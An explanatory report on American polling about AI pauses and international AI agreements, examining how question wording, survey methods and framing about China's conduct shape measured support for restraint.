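# American polling on AI treaties and pauses, and how support depends on what China does

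## The questions pollsters ask about AI restraint and China

Since the spring of 2023, pollsters have asked Americans whether AI companies should slow down or pause, and whether governments should put AI under international rules. Majorities often favor some kind of restraint. Some pollsters also tell respondents what the Chinese government does, or what it might gain, and ask what the United States should do in that case. Answers can change a lot with the wording, so a headline like "most Americans want an AI pause" is hard to interpret without reading the question.

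In this report, a *pause* is a temporary stop to developing AI systems more powerful than existing ones. An *international AI agreement* is a treaty or other commitment by which several countries limit AI development or follow common safety rules. *Unilateral restraint* means that the United States slows or limits its own AI development whether or not China does. *Mutual restraint* means that both countries slow or limit their AI development.

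### How China entered the argument

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published the best-known call for a pause, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on March 22, 2023. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter, which has 31,810 signatures, does not mention China. "All key actors" may well include Chinese labs, but someone who heard about the letter in 2023 could just as easily have thought of OpenAI and Google.

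Nine days later, Future of Life Institute staff responded to the objection that other countries would catch up during a pause. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they wrote that nobody wins by building powerful systems that may prove uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. The second argument applies only to a short pause, and activists were soon asking for longer ones. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, wants developers to stop training more powerful systems until they know how to build them safely and under democratic control, which could take many years.

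For a pause of that length, the group wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. It accepts much of the critics' argument, reasoning that no country will give up a competitive advantage for long if others keep going.

Most prominent advocates take this position. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, depicts a supporter of a US-China agreement arguing with an opponent who keeps mistaking the proposal for a unilateral pause. The supporter cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, whose stated goal is to have enough major powers willing to halt that no country falls behind by stopping. He also cites David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first,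 followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

Some advocates would clearly be glad to see America pause first, so the supporter's conclusion that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" is slightly overstated. PauseAI's 2024 proposal opens with the claim that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, above all the United States, or even California by itself. The group sees this as a first step toward a treaty, since a unilateral pause cannot last without other countries. In the same passage, it cites American support of 64 to 69 percent for "a pause", without specifying whether China would pause too.

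### The dispute in 2026

The same argument reached the White House in September 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down jointly. Amodei did not think voluntary action by one company would be enough. He asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" like China. Several of his biggest rivals agreed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

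President Trump did not. Speaking to reporters in Ireland the next day, he said some guardrails were possible, but that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted safety measures, provided the country kept its edge over China.

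Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that favors talks on slowing AI, offers two readings of the remark. Chinese cooperation might change the administration's mind, or the administration might oppose a pause regardless and be using China as a justification. The think tank also argues that an agreement would depend more on self-interest than on trust, since the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear an uncontrollable AI, especially one built hastily by an American lab.

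During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Berkowitz adds that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

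Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent described a dialogue in which the US and China would share testing methods and set up a direct alert line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC afterward that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He also said American labs must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

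None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. Poll questions about mutual restraint are therefore still hypothetical, and respondents have to imagine the terms.

### Four situations and what "yes" means in each

A pollster can leave China out of the question, or can describe China as restraining itself too, continuing to develop AI and possibly taking the lead, or signing an agreement and then cheating. A *conditional question* is one that states what China does or might gain, then asks what the United States should do. The sample questions below are illustrations, not items from real surveys.

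A poll question that doesn't mention China might read, "Would you support or oppose a pause in the development of more powerful AI systems?" A respondent who says yes wants less AI development, but the answer shows little else. Some people will picture the whole world pausing, others will picture only American companies pausing, and many will not have thought about who would pause. Someone who wants a treaty and someone who wants the United States to pause alone would both say yes.

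A pollster might ask, "Would you support or oppose a pause if the United States and China both took part?" A "yes" means that the respondent would accept the drawbacks of a pause if the main rival shared them, but it doesn't show that they would support one without China. Because China's participation supposedly removes the fear of falling behind, the remaining reasons to answer "no" are a wish for the benefits of AI, worry about the economic cost, or disbelief that China would do its part.

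A pollster could ask, "Should the United States pause even if China does not, and may take the lead in AI?" Someone who says yes ranks the danger of AI, or some other objection to it, above the danger of losing the lead. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), comes close to that view. She does not see why Chinese competition should keep Americans from being "more human about it". A "no" is harder to interpret. Trump would say no, and so might Yudkowsky, whose whole proposal depends on other powers stopping too. A low share of yes answers is therefore weak evidence that people oppose a treaty.

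A pollster might ask, "The United States and China have agreed to a pause, and China has secretly broken the agreement. Should the United States keep to it?" Someone might say yes because they think more powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it, or because they want to give diplomacy time to bring China back into line. Someone who says no may still think signing was right, having supported the agreement only as long as China kept to it.

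Pollsters can also ask people to predict *compliance*, meaning whether China would do what it promised in an agreement. This is a question about beliefs, and a person can expect China to cheat yet favor a treaty if inspectors could catch the cheating. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue relies on this kind of inspection, proposing that each country monitor the other's data centers.

Poll results can differ widely even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that the public is made up of four kinds of people, in the proportions given here.

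| Illustrative group | Share | China not mentioned | China pauses too | China carries on | China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a pause whatever China does | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants a treaty, and would keep to it while seeking to repair a breach | 15% | Depends on what they assume | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants a treaty only while both sides comply | 35% | Depends on what they assume | Yes | No | No |
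| Opposes any pause | 30% | No | No | No | No |
| Total saying yes | | 20% to 70% | 70% | 20% | 35% |

An advocate could quote honest answers from this public showing that 70 percent want a pause, and an opponent could quote others showing that 80 percent reject one.

### How to read the polls

A *support-or-oppose question* presents one proposal and asks whether the respondent favors it. The format is simple and easy to repeat over the years, but respondents can say yes without giving anything up, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal. A *forced choice* makes the respondent pick between two or more stated positions, sometimes with a "not sure" option. This shows what respondents prioritize, but the result depends on how fairly the pollster wrote each position and whether the respondent's real view is among them. Someone who wants a treaty with China has no good answer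 if the only choices are to slow down alone or to race ahead.

In a *before-and-after question*, the pollster asks the same people the same question twice and gives them an argument or a fact in between. The pollster can see whose answers changed but cannot be sure that the new information changed them, since some people shift because they have noticed what the pollster is testing, or because being asked again made them think harder.

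A *survey experiment* deals with that problem by randomly assigning respondents different wordings or information. If 500 people read that China has joined a pause and another 500 read that it has refused, the two groups should be alike apart from chance, and any difference in their answers too large to be chance comes from the wording. In a *public consultation survey*, respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before giving their opinions. The survey estimates what people would think after hearing both sides, which may differ from what they ordinarily think.

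Polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. Pollsters choose the members of a *probability panel* at random from the population, for instance by drawing home addresses. Members of an *opt-in panel* volunteer, often in return for small rewards. Pollsters use *weighting* with both, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If people without a college degree are 60 percent of adults but only 50 percent of a sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the pollster does not measure. If volunteers for online surveys like technology more than other people of the same age and education, that bias stays in the results, and it matters more than usual when the subject is AI.

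The *margin of error* is how far a survey result would usually fall from the true figure because of random sampling alone. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people surveyed. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points either way, so the result would be that close to the true figure in 95 of 100 such surveys.

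Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The margin is about 6.2 points both for 250 Republicans within the same sample and for the difference between two experimental groups of 500, so a four-point gap between those two groups could easily be chance. Weighting usually widens the margin further. For an opt-in panel, the margin also depends on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers resemble a random sample. Margins of error don't account for the effect of a loaded question.

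### The main pollsters

- Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organization in Washington that takes no policy positions and surveys a probability panel.
- Gallup, a polling company, also has a probability panel. It has run AI surveys with partners, among them the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works to strengthen American technological competitiveness.
- YouGov is a commercial firm that polls an opt-in online panel, for its own publications and for paying clients.
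- AP-NORC is a joint center of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and uses NORC's probability panel. When 64 percent of adults told it in 2026 that AI is developing "too fast", as Fortune reported, the answer left open whether they meant American AI or everyone's.
- The Quinnipiac University Poll, run by a university in Connecticut, has traditionally telephoned randomly selected numbers instead of keeping a panel.
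- The AI Policy Institute is a think tank that campaigns for stricter government regulation of advanced AI and publishes polls on the subject.

Of these six, only the AI Policy Institute exists to advocate a policy on AI. Its numbers can still be accurate, since many of its 2023 surveys drew respondents from YouGov's panel, which news organizations also use. But a sponsor chooses what to ask and which results to publicize, so the wording of an advocate's question deserves more scrutiny than the percentage.

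## Support for pauses, treaties and joint rules when Chinese behavior is left out

On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in an open letter twelve days earlier. Respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted researchers to pause certain large AI systems for at least six months "world-wide", citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine percent supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" (41 percent strongly and 28 percent somewhat), 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent were unsure.

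The question gave only the case for a pause, so a week later YouGov tested whether that had inflated support. Between April 7 and 11, it showed 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings, chosen at random. A question about a six-month pause that didn't mention the letter drew 57 percent support and 22 percent opposition. The original wording drew 61 and 19 percent. A third version, which added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", drew 60 and 20 percent. About a fifth of each group took neither side. Other summaries of this poll differ by about a point, giving 58 to 61 percent support and 19 to 23 percent opposition.

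YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. That is fair for large effects, but only about 333 people saw each version, so two groups could easily differ by seven points through chance. The critics in the third version talked about lost economic benefits and didn't mention a rival country, so the experiment doesn't show how well support holds up when critics raise that concern.

Support under the original wording fell from 69 to 61 percent in about a week, a larger drop than sampling error would usually produce. The second poll covered only citizens and asked about human extinction before asking about the pause, instead of after. The letter was also less recent by then. Any of these might explain the drop. In early June, 56 percent of 2,000 respondents supported a six-month pause and 20 percent opposed it, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022),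 a catalog of polls that the research group updated until January 2024.

Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question in April 2023. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov had given a number, and it briefly described the view of technology leaders who disagreed. Respondents could also say that they were neutral. The group estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause, 25 percent would oppose it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know.

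Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing explains the lower support. The neutral option must have attracted some lukewarm supporters, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Among respondents who took a side, 67 percent favored a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll, compared with 75 percent under YouGov's most balanced wording.

The 51 percent figure may also be too low because the respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with one closer to the census, using the same questions in late 2024. The Prolific sample saw less risk in AI, and 57 percent of it supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the other sample. Demographic differences generally explained little of the gap between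 the samples. If the same was true in 2023, Rethink Priorities' adjustments for age, education, party and other characteristics would not have fixed the problem.

Support for a pause was also rather shallow. In the same survey, 72 percent said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. The researchers warned that questions about such an unfamiliar subject can elicit "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when asked.

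### Slowing, pausing and banning

The most quoted number from 2023 comes from a survey of 1,001 voters that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute from July 18 to 21. TIME reported a year later that 82 percent of Americans "prefer slowing down AI development", compared with 8 percent who wanted it to accelerate. Respondents read brief arguments and then chose between "We should go slowly and deliberately" and "We should speed up development". Someone who was content with the current pace and only wanted companies to be careful could have picked the first.

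On a separate question in the survey, 72 percent chose slowing down. The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the survey, compares this with 8 percent for speeding up in its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. AI Impacts' question-by-question list gives 12 percent instead of 8, so the release seems to have combined figures from two questions. The list also includes the same voters' responses to two firmer proposals.

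| Question put to the same 1,001 voters, July 2023 | For restraint | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go slowly and deliberately" or "speed up development" | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "Slow down" development and deployment, or do both "more quickly" | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| It would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |

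Support is 33 points lower for the legal pause than for the vaguest item. Some of that gap comes from the different formats, but I expect a good part comes from the substance, since a law is a much bigger commitment than a preference for care.

Between the last two rows, opposition stays flat while the undecided share doubles. Many voters who liked the idea of slower progress seem to have been unsure about making it law rather than opposed to it. Republicans favored the legal pause by about two to one, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*.

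None of these questions gave respondents the option of keeping AI development at its current pace. A March 2023 poll of 2,052 people by the British firm Public First, which AI Impacts also lists, did include that option. Thirty-nine percent wanted development to continue at around the same pace, 33 percent wanted it slower and 11 percent wanted it faster. Slowing down was still three times as popular as speeding up, but it did not have the majority support found in the other questions. In the same poll, 24 percent called a ban on new AI research a good idea and 48 percent called it a bad one.

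Bans on only some kinds of AI get much more support. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people see the moral status of AI systems, surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact statements, which respondents rated on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One supports "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Another supports "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train such systems, and a third supports a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs.

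*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63 percent agreed with the ban on smarter-than-human AI, 64 percent with the global ban on data centers and 70 percent with the global ban on sentience, while 69 percent supported a six-month pause. The institute excludes people with no opinion from its percentages, as Pauketat and colleagues explain, so its figures look higher than YouGov's. If YouGov had done the same, its bare pause question would have shown 72 percent support.

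These numbers are not clear evidence of support for a treaty. People agreed just as readily with global bans on AI-enhanced humans (71 percent) and robot-human hybrids (72 percent), so the answers may reflect a general dislike of strange technology more than a view on how countries should control AI.

Some respondents also tended to agree with whatever they read. Seventy-one percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37 percent agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108 percent, so at least about 8 percent of respondents must have agreed with both.

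### The 2025 poll on superhuman AI

For a later Future of Life Institute poll, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

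The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents want developers never to build superhuman AI, or to wait until they can prove it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would allow it once its safety and controllability are confirmed. For "expert-level AI", which performs about as well as skilled professionals, 17 percent said never and 40 percent wanted to wait for that proof.

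Five percent wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute released the poll alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Its *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the other 95 percent includes people who were unsure and people who would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 16 percent in total accept development under current conditions and places another 16 percent in an "ambiguous" group. A majority of 64 percent still favored restraint.

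The poll also asked about several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, and respondents could support more than one. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12 percent opposed it. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. These figures don't show which approach people would choose if they had to pick one. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both.

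People who know more about AI may want more caution, but this seems to depend on how knowledge is measured. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 79 percent of high scorers called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46 percent.

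### Opinion in 2026

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes a proposal very close to a pause. It would make building AI systems more powerful than existing ones illegal "for the time being", until research has proved that they would be safe. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, using opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

Respondents preferred this temporary ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, with 19 percent not sure. But they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent, with 13 percent not sure. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

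This also applies to the 2023 pause polls. A question that asks whether people support or oppose a pause doesn't include an alternative, so respondents assume one. Anyone who thought the alternative was to do nothing had a reason to support a pause, even if they would have preferred safety rules to a pause.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

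Between September 24 and 28, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from its probability panel about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points. The result is about the pace of AI in the United States, since Labow specifies "AI technology in the U.S.", although Fortune's account of the poll did not say which country's AI respondents had in mind.

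Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say American AI is moving "too quickly", by 76 to 54 percent. The parties also differed on whether the government should prioritize competition with other countries, but similar shares of both wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. People can believe American AI is moving too fast and still want the country to stay ahead, and AP-NORC did not make respondents choose between the two.

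In a 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71 percent of respondents said AI development was too fast, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 49 percent said so. Opinion has probably moved toward caution since then, but the surveys used different samples and questions, so the size of the shift is unknown.

### International rules

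The poll questions so far are about slowing or stopping AI, usually with no mention of where. Pollsters have asked about international rules much less often, and mostly about safety standards or military uses rather than limits on development.

In one of the earliest polls, Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 people in 2017. According to figures listed by AI Impacts, 71 percent agreed that there should be national regulations on AI and 14 percent disagreed, while 67 percent agreed that there should be international regulations and 16 percent disagreed. People who supported one kind of regulation apparently supported the other, but they didn't have to consider the drawbacks of international rules to answer either question.

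In its July 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute gave voters brief arguments and then asked them to choose between international and national regulation of AI. Forty-one percent preferred international regulation, 24 percent preferred national regulation, and 35 percent picked neither. Sixty percent also wanted military AI regulated internationally, as nuclear weapons are, and 17 percent were opposed. Pollsters have also asked about a treaty on autonomous weapons, and RAND, a research organization, has asked about multinational oversight.

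In the 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, respondents' top choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI was "international scientific organizations", narrowly ahead of national regulatory agencies. Trusting scientists from many countries does not necessarily mean wanting governments to bind one another by treaty. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, finds general public support for international governance of AI.

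The most detailed recent question comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. It described a proposal for the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. The question included supporters' arguments that AI risks cross borders and that coordinating with allies would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. It also included opponents' arguments that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions".

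| June 2026, shared safety standards with other countries | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Democrats | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Republicans | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Independents | 60% | 16% | 24% |

The six-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance, since each group had only about 350 people. Sixty-six percent of Republicans supported a formal safety review for advanced models in the United States, and 18 percent opposed it. Their support for rules shared with other countries was 17 points lower, and their opposition was nearly twice as high. Among Democrats, support was nine points lower for shared rules. The two questions also gave different counterarguments, so the involvement of other countries may not explain the whole drop.

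China appears in this question only in the opponents' argument, as an adversary that would stay outside the rules. A majority still supported shared standards after reading that argument. These standards would be common safety rules, most naturally among allies, and someone could support them while wanting American development to go as fast as the rules permit.

None of these polls names China as a partner in a joint pause or joint rules. The closest wording is "global" in the Sentience Institute's statements and "world-wide" in YouGov's description of the open letter. Both words include China if taken literally, but respondents had to infer that.

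### Who respondents think would stop

The wording of most pause questions gives respondents little help in deciding who would have to stop.

| Question | Result | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, bare wording | 57% support, 22% oppose | Not stated |
| YouGov, April 2023, original wording | 61% support, 19% oppose | Signatories want a "world-wide" pause; the proposal itself names no country |
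| AI Policy Institute, July 2023, legal pause | 49% support, 25% oppose | Not stated, though "legally enforced" suggests American law |
| Sentience Institute, 2023, large data centers | 64% agree | Every country |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025, immediate pause | 64% support | Not stated |

Adding "world-wide" or "global" does not appear to have raised support noticeably in these surveys, as it should have if people were picturing an American pause and worrying about rivals. Support under YouGov's two wordings differs by four points, which is within the range of chance, and the Sentience Institute's global ban on data centers got about as much support as its ban on smarter-than-human AI, which named no place. Perhaps most people already assumed that everyone would stop. Perhaps they didn't think about other countries at all, in which case a reminder about China could change their answers.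 The comparisons are rough, since each pair of questions differed in more than geography.

Rethink Priorities found no party divide on a pause, although Democrats favored federal regulation more than Republicans did. It suggested that some respondents may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, and the open letter did ask the labs to act first. Such a pause raises the same question about foreign competitors, but a respondent who pictures OpenAI and Google agreeing to wait six months may not consider it.

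Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll read descriptions of advanced AI that named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all American companies, as developers. Yet 59 percent called "competing with other countries" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64 percent wanted to delay developing it or never build it, at least 23 percent must have held both views. Those people could consistently support a halt that binds every country and oppose one that binds only the United States, but Bryson Gillette did not ask which kind of halt they had in mind.

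## Choices between caution and staying ahead of China

In most of the questions about pauses and international rules, respondents can favor restraint without giving anything up. Other pollsters have included a tradeoff, either by adding a phrase like "even if it slows down AI development" or by making respondents choose between caution and a competing goal.

Pollsters describe the downside of caution differently. Some say only that AI would develop more slowly. Others mention China or other rivals as a reason to go fast, without saying that caution would let them get ahead. A few warn that caution could make the United States lose its lead. In most questions without that warning, between 75 and 86 percent of Americans choose caution. Support looks weaker in questions with the warning, but few pollsters have asked them, and those questions differ in other ways too.

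### When caution only costs speed

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent of American adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if AI advanced more slowly as a result. Nine percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Gallup's partner on the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for going slowly.

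Gallup's question is fairer than many because both options have a drawback. It still leans toward caution, because the cautious option keeps rules in place and the fast one removes some. People who were content with the existing rules, or didn't know what they were, could easily choose the cautious option. That option also included data security, which matters to people who worry about leaked medical records but have never thought about dangerous AI. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so the 80 percent figure does not measure support for new limits.

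Ninety-seven percent of respondents thought AI safety and security should be subject to some kind of rules, but they agreed less about who should write them. Fifty-four percent wanted the US government to write rules for private companies, and 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set, so some people must have chosen both. Seventy-two percent wanted outside experts to evaluate AI systems before release.

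Gallup and the think tank surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed, but reports that trust in AI remained low and that people had become less optimistic about AI's effects on the economy and jobs. In 2025, 56 percent of those who favored speed trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 30 percent of those who favored rules. Since trust has not risen, there is little reason to think the preference for rules has weakened.

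In September 2026, 86 percent of adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Respondents did not have to choose between this and a competing proposal. Still, the new requirement was at least as popular as keeping existing rules, even though it goes further.

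The word "requiring" may have increased support, since 74 percent of respondents in the same poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Two days later, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including safety assessments by third parties. Those measures resemble what respondents wanted, but respondents wanted them to be mandatory.

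Many respondents want slower development. Quinnipiac also asked what "AI companies in the U.S." should do about the pace of development, and offered four options. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. A warning that safety standards might slow AI down will not put off many of the 77 percent who already want it to slow down or stop.

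Polls that mention no downside to caution support this interpretation. In *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, 2026, respondents said whether they prioritized safety or innovation. Seventy-six percent chose safety, 12 percent chose innovation and 11 percent were not sure. That is slightly less support for safety than Gallup and Quinnipiac found when their questions mentioned a downside. Support was similar in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), where 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23 percent preferred speed even if it led to mistakes.

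Most pause questions don't specify whose companies would slow down, but the Quinnipiac question about pace is about American companies and leaves out Chinese ones. Taken literally, it measures something close to support for unilateral restraint, though some respondents may have assumed that other countries would slow down too.

Many Americans who favor caution on AI also want the United States to stay ahead of other countries. Sixty-nine percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least 46 percent must have wanted both that and for American companies to slow down or stop. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and at least 59 percent must have said this while also choosing safety rules over speed.

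These views don't necessarily conflict. Someone might think that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety, or that safer AI will win in the long run. Others may not have connected the two questions. As Claims Journal points out, Quinnipiac's results don't show which goal respondents would put first.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from the same week. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said this about competing with China. The second figure is well below Quinnipiac's 69 percent, perhaps because it excludes people who gave competition a lower rating. Most people evidently feel more strongly about human control. But respondents rated each goal separately and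 could have called both extremely important, so the ratings don't show what they would give up to achieve either.

### When China appears only as a reason to hurry

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The margin of error for the whole sample was 3.4 points.

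The careful approach also had a national security rationale, which was to prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A respondent who regarded China as the main threat could therefore choose caution to keep American AI out of Chinese hands. Sixty-three percent of respondents thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, including 73 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats, and only 14 percent disagreed.

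The careful option, as TIME quotes it, also mentioned no drawback. In most of the policy questions in a later survey, from June 2026, the AI Policy Institute did pair each option with the strongest objection to it.

Another question in the 2024 survey is more relevant to international AI agreements. Fifty percent of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to keep "any country" from building powerful AI, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Twenty-three percent thought it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The remaining 27 percent chose neither.

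More than twice as many people preferred restraint for everyone to an American victory. But in this question, the United States would use its power to impose that restraint, and there is no mention of China agreeing to it. "Any country" literally includes the United States, though some respondents probably pictured their own country policing everyone else's AI. The question is also worded as if the United States were ahead. Respondents who wanted a treaty negotiated between equals would have had to pick the closest option or say neither.

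The 50 percent is 25 points below the support for a careful approach. Mentioning China in the fast option may explain some of the difference, but the proposed restraint was also far more ambitious. Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that people do not see "stopping AI development" as an option and also dislike giving companies free rein. He thinks they want development with guardrails. The institute's 2026 results are consistent with that, since voters preferred safety standards to a temporary ban by a wide margin.

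In December 2025, Fox News asked voters a simpler question, whether they favored careful development of AI to manage potential risks to the United States or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*). About eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development.

A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly ran the Fox News poll, interviewing 1,001 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. The margin of error was three points. Fox News found about as much support for caution as the AI Policy Institute had, so the institute's sponsorship is unlikely to explain much of the 75 percent support in its own poll.

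A majority of every group that Balara mentions favored caution. Support was higher among women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 than among men, Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65, and higher among mothers than fathers. The voters disagreed more about who should regulate AI: 28 percent chose the tech industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

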